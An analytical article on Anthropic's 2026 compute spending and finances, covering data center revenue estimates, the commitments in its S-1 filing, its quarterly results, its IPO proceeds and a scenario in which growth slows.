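Anthropic projected that in 2026 it would spend more than twice as much on training as on inference, which corresponds to the first row or slightly less inference. On that split, the $1.3 billion is a little optimistic but not absurd. But Anthropic made the projection before it knew how fast demand would grow, and it may since have moved chips from training to serving customers. If so, one of the lower rows is closer. The capacity figure is also uncertain. If Measured AI counts total power, including cooling, all the revenue figures should be about 30% higher.

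If River Bend did the same mix of work as the rest of the company, it would account for about $380 million of revenue a month and the margin would fall to 47%. That is close to the 52% of revenue that Anthropic as a whole had left after compute costs in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion.

The average may understate what an early opening is worth, because Anthropic could keep its training where it is and use all of the new servers for customers it would otherwise turn away. During a shortage like the one in spring 2026, the higher estimate is a fair guide to the value of an extra month. Hut 8 expects River Bend to open in the second quarter of 2027, and the higher estimate applies only if those customers are still waiting then.

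That had become less certain by autumn. Revenue grew by almost 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's models, which had lost ground to OpenAI's in practical use, and expects growth to pick up again. More data centers do little to fix that problem. Growth of 45% a quarter is still about 4.4-fold a year, but that is less than the fivefold growth in Amodei's example, in which a company that bought enough capacity for tenfold growth goes bankrupt.

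Parekh's newsletter also cites a calculation that is hard to reconcile with the Louisiana estimate. The energy analyst Hans Royal found that the most advanced labs could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour for electricity and still earn a return on inference. River Bend would use about 240,000 megawatt-hours a month at full power, so $1.3 billion in monthly revenue would be about $5,400 per megawatt-hour, or $9,000 if it ran at 60% of capacity. A data center can't pay more for electricity than it earns in total, so Royal must have assumed considerably higher revenue. All these figures are far above the typical wholesale price of $50, which is why Anthropic cares much more about when it gets power than about what the power costs.

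### What the capacity is for

Fifteen gigawatts is far more than Anthropic needed to train most of its 2026 models. Anthropic wrote in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had trained most of them with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the efficiency of Microsoft's Atlanta site, a gigawatt of computers equals about 1.2 million H100s, which would finish 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. A site the size of River Bend would need about ten days.

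Many of Anthropic's chips are older or do less work per watt, so its actual times would be longer. Some of its models may also have taken much more than 10^26 operations. Still, a run ten times as large would occupy a gigawatt for less than a month, so the final training runs of released models can't account for two thirds of Anthropic's computing. Most of what it calls training is probably research: experiments with new methods, trial runs, models it never releases, and reinforcement learning.

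Amodei told Patel that models improve roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each additional dollar adds less. A company with $100 billion a year to spend on compute might therefore gain more by serving customers or hiring engineers than by raising the share it spends on research from 50% to 70%. Patel objected that if AI progress is as valuable as Amodei believes, a lab should spend more than half of its compute budget on research and accept losses.

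Amodei used the same $100 billion for a simple model of an AI company's profits. It spends half on inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half on research. After paying for all of its compute, it has $50 billion left. The company chooses the total in advance, but customers decide the split:

- If demand fills $70 billion worth of compute, revenue is $210 billion and profit $110 billion, but research gets only $30 billion.
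- If demand fills $30 billion worth, research gets $70 billion, revenue is $90 billion, and the company loses $10 billion.

In this model, profit is a sign that the company bought too little compute. Patel asked whether Anthropic was forecasting profits because it was systematically underinvesting in compute. Amodei denied it, saying that demand was hard to predict and that the company could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic reported a slight operating profit for the June quarter, in the middle of its shortage, which fits the model.

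Under the model, protecting research may be another reason to sign so many contracts, apart from serving current customers. When demand is higher than Anthropic expected, its researchers lose chips, and worse research means weaker AI models a year later. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing as putting research at the center of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic wants its AI to do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Thousands of copies of Claude running experiments would be doing research, even though the hardware would be running inference, and the number of paying customers wouldn't limit how many copies Anthropic could use.

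## What the IPO filing shows about who pays and who bears the risk

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts and main contracts before it could sell shares to the public. It did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. The company amended the filing at least three times before its shares began trading on 19 November.

The accounts show that other companies pay for most of the construction. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 3% of its revenue. In 2025, Microsoft was spending that much in less than two days. But by the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, as Global Data Center Hub found in the filing.

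### Leases that had not yet begun

These leases came to about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 and grew more than sixfold in the next six months. They start between 2026 and 2028. American accounting rules generally count a lease as a debt only once it has started, so the $321.4 billion was not yet on Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic's purchase commitments, the minimum amounts it has promised to buy from suppliers, rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion over the same period.

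The $50.2 billion and the $50 billion that Anthropic had announced seven weeks earlier are probably different sums, though the amounts are very close. The lease figure covers every landlord and chip lessor, while the announcement was about one project. The lease figure also probably leaves out the project's TPUs, because the parties were still negotiating their financing in May 2026. Without chips, ten years' rent for all five Fluidstack sites would be about $27 billion at the rates in TeraWulf's leases. Longer terms and Fluidstack's own charges would raise that, so the five sites may account for a large part of the $50.2 billion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have linked the two figures publicly.

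The $50.2 billion is also separate from the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced, which other companies borrowed.

### Why reports give different totals

News reports between late September and mid-November put Anthropic's commitments at figures from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported an early total from a draft. After the public filing, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave a figure for cloud contracts, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) included leased chips. Anthropic did not give its own total until the first amendment to the filing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) described in detail. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to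 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) covered a later update.

| Total | Reported by | Version of the filing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Almazora | Draft, September | At least this much to six partners over roughly a decade |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | Draft, October | Cloud services, TPUs and up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | 26 October | Cloud services from the main partners |
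| $542–567 billion | Forlini | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts plus an estimate of $125–150 billion |
| $630 billion | Tully | 26 October | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | 26 October | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | 10 November | The same categories, updated |

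Some of the differences come from timing. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was $111 billion in the October draft, $114.5 billion in the filing of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. Agreements signed or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion to Anthropic's minimum obligations, so any total based on the half-year accounts was already far out of date.

Anthropic expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion worth of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but it left this estimate out of its table of commitments. Forlini added it in, and the $150 billion "in negotiation" in the draft is probably the same item. The $895.4 billion covers signed agreements, so it presumably excludes the estimate. Adding the estimate would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

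The original filing left the overall total blank. The June leases, the June purchase commitments and the later agreements add up to $832 billion, close to the figure Mowshowitz gave. But Global Data Center Hub warns that these categories overlap. An amended contract, for example, could appear both in the June figures and among the later agreements. Anthropic's own total is therefore the safest one to use.

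A widely read report by Forlini also misdates the $417 billion of contracts, saying that Anthropic signed them on 31 December 2025. According to the filing, Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments on that day came to at most $104.8 billion, even if none of them overlapped. The last audited accounts end on 31 December, and Anthropic most likely signed the $417 billion of contracts after that.

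### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, covering $895.4 billion would take about 13 years of revenue.

The comparison makes the burden look heavier than it is, because it assumes that revenue stops growing. Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It earned more than three times the 2025 total in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The payments also run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) gave the schedule from the first amendment, and the later update changed it only slightly:

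| Period | First amendment | Later update | Average per year in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion | |

The middle row is the filing's total for the years up to 2030 minus the amount for the first 12 months. The last row of payments assumes that everything else falls between 2031 and 2045, as nearly all of it does.

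The schedule is reassuring about the 2030s but not about the next few years. In the first 12 months, Anthropic must pay slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace, before salaries. After that, the average annual payment rises by about two thirds. Anthropic therefore needs to roughly double its revenue within a year or two to cover these payments and its other costs. Its revenue has grown this fast before, more than tripling between the first and third quarters of 2026.

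Five-year chip leases that start between 2026 and 2028 will end between 2031 and 2033, and Anthropic will then need new chips, so the drop in payments after 2030 doesn't mean that computing will get cheaper for the company. The payments left after the leases end are probably mainly for buildings and power.

### The cost of reserving too little

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, although its revenue had grown by 47%:

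| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation-matching charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

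Anthropic said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It didn't say how much more, but even a small difference would account for the loss. If the short-term price was 13% higher, reserving the same capacity in advance would have saved about $567 million. The real difference is probably larger, so Anthropic might have made a profit despite the donation charges if it had predicted demand better.

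Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX costs about $3.75 billion a quarter, and either side can soon end it. If Anthropic counts such a contract as a short-term commitment, much of the $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX.

Going without the extra compute might have been worse. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than Anthropic spent on short-term compute. Other new capacity must have contributed to that growth, and researchers probably used some of the short-term compute. Still, Anthropic was turning customers away, so it had good reason to pay a high price for servers it could use immediately.

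Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but it reveals little about the cost of computing. Nearly all of it came from notes that would convert into shares, which Anthropic had to record at a higher value as the company became more valuable. That increase used no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in those six months, as Tully reported, and about $3.45 billion remained after spending on property and equipment.

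### Long contracts with suppliers, short ones with customers

Anthropic now risks buying too much capacity, because much of its new capacity comes under take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. About $441 billion of the seven contracts Tully examined, or 70% of their total value, is non-cancellable. Anthropic has some room to back out of the other 30%, depending on the notice periods and fees.

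Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which are services customers had agreed to buy but Anthropic had not yet provided. That is less than one quarter's revenue, and about 15% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the 12 months from October 2026.

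| Contract | Typical length | If demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-based sales to businesses | Often no fixed term | The customer can use less or leave |
| Chips leased through Broadcom's platform | Five years | Anthropic keeps paying until the lease ends |
| Purchase commitments | One to 20 years | Anthropic owes at least the minimum |
| Some dedicated power and data center arrangements | 20 years at first | Anthropic keeps paying, and the price rises each year |

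Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. These figures show strong demand, but they don't show how loyal customers would be if a rival had a better or cheaper model, and customers who can increase their spending this fast can also cut it quickly.

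Anthropic has been trying to get more certainty by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Kahn reported that these contracts can't be cancelled. In exchange for the discount, customers take on some of the risk.

The 20-year power arrangements are the hardest to match with customer commitments. They include annual escalators, which raise the price every year. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of the increases, but at an assumed 3% a year, a first-year payment of $100 million would grow to about $175 million in the twentieth year. Its fuel payments at some planned gas-powered sites are also uncapped, so they could rise even if the price of using Claude was falling.

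Global Data Center Hub argues that the power plants couldn't be financed without such terms. Lenders want a buyer who will pay for decades whatever happens to the price of gas. If Anthropic stopped paying, lessors could at least sell the chips, but the owner of a gas plant built for one group of data centers would have fewer ways to recover its money. This may be a little too pessimistic, because a plant with a good grid connection could sell its electricity to others.

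The power contracts will also outlast the computers. A building with a 20-year contract could go through four sets of chips on five-year leases. This gives Anthropic some flexibility, since it can stop leasing chips or choose better ones after five years. But it would still owe money for power and space, and without new chips it couldn't earn anything from them.

In one case, Anthropic is itself a guarantor. It promised to cover up to $500 million of the power contract of a colocation provider, a company that rents out space in its data centers. Anthropic could therefore lose money if the provider fails to pay, though the guarantee is small compared with those Google and Broadcom have made for Anthropic.

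### What the share sale added

Anthropic raised much more from its share sale than it had planned. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares, from the company and some existing shareholders, at $70 to $78 each. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion and the existing shareholders the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave a total of $81.3 billion, already a record, which leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had the right to buy.

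Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. All of them make chips or sell computing power, so some of their money will probably return to them as payments from Anthropic.

The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees, enough to cover roughly 17 months of its committed payments. Tully counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sales, which raised the total to about $240 billion.

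Investors seemed comfortable with the commitments, which they could read about before buying. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the sale price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. A first-day rise is better evidence of demand for the shares than of Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers in 2029.

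### If growth slows

The filing allows a rough estimate of what would happen if growth slowed sharply. Suppose revenue grows by 5% a quarter from October 2026, or about 22% a year, and Anthropic buys no computing power beyond its existing commitments. Suppose also that the payments due between October 2027 and December 2030 are spread evenly over that period, and that Anthropic's other costs stay at $20 billion a year, about their annual rate in the second quarter of 2026.

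| Year to the end of September | Revenue | Committed payments | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $76.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $20 billion | $14.0 billion short |
| 2028 | $93.3 billion | $117.2 billion | $20 billion | $43.9 billion short |
| 2029 | $113.4 billion | $117.2 billion | $20 billion | $23.8 billion short |
| 2030 | $137.8 billion | $117.2 billion | $20 billion | $0.6 billion left over |

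Over the first three years, Anthropic would be about $82 billion short. It could cover this from its $240 billion and have around $158 billion left. Without the share sale, it would still have had about $40 billion left after covering the shortfall.

Anthropic could therefore survive much slower growth, at least on these assumptions. If revenue didn't grow at all, its money would last until late 2030. If a price war permanently cut revenue by a third, the money would run out about a year earlier. In both cases Anthropic would presumably try to renegotiate or sublet its capacity long before the money ran out.

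The calculation leaves out taxes, interest and the short-term compute that Anthropic was still buying in autumn 2026. It treats every commitment as fixed, although Anthropic can cancel some of them. It also assumes even payments. If more of the money is due in 2029 and 2030, revenue has longer to grow before those payments.

The commitments in the table don't include the full cost of chips. Anthropic is ordering many of its chips later than its buildings, so if demand is strong, it will have to pay for those chips in addition to the amounts listed.

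Shareholders would bear the loss first in this scenario. Anthropic would use their money to pay landlords, lenders and cloud companies in full, and the guarantees from Google and Broadcom would be needed only if it could no longer pay them. Most shareholders would have little influence over how the company responded. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Business partners' shares normally have no votes.

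### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Forlini's request for comment on the day of the filing, so its case comes from the filing and Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's main answer is that, as a rule, he plans for a 10th-percentile revenue outcome. In the filing, the company also said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve.

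Anthropic's third-quarter spending supports the claim about demand, since a company with spare computing capacity wouldn't spend $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity. Amodei's rule is harder to check. By November 2026, Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments were at least about eight times what they had been when he described the rule in December 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind its newer contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether growth of 5% a quarter would be better or worse than its cautious case.

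Anthropic is less confident in the filing than Amodei is. To earn the cash for its commitments, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also said that it expects growth to slow and cannot promise any growth. Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic's need for rapid growth also follows from the size of its commitments.

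Anthropic can also point out that its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. The shortage of computing power probably caused part of this increase, because a company with too few servers keeps them busy and has little reason to cut prices.

That will be harder to maintain as the new data centers open. To earn the same amount per dollar on the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, Anthropic would need about $147 billion of revenue in those 12 months. Revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter, slower than in the third quarter of 2026 but far faster than in the scenario above.
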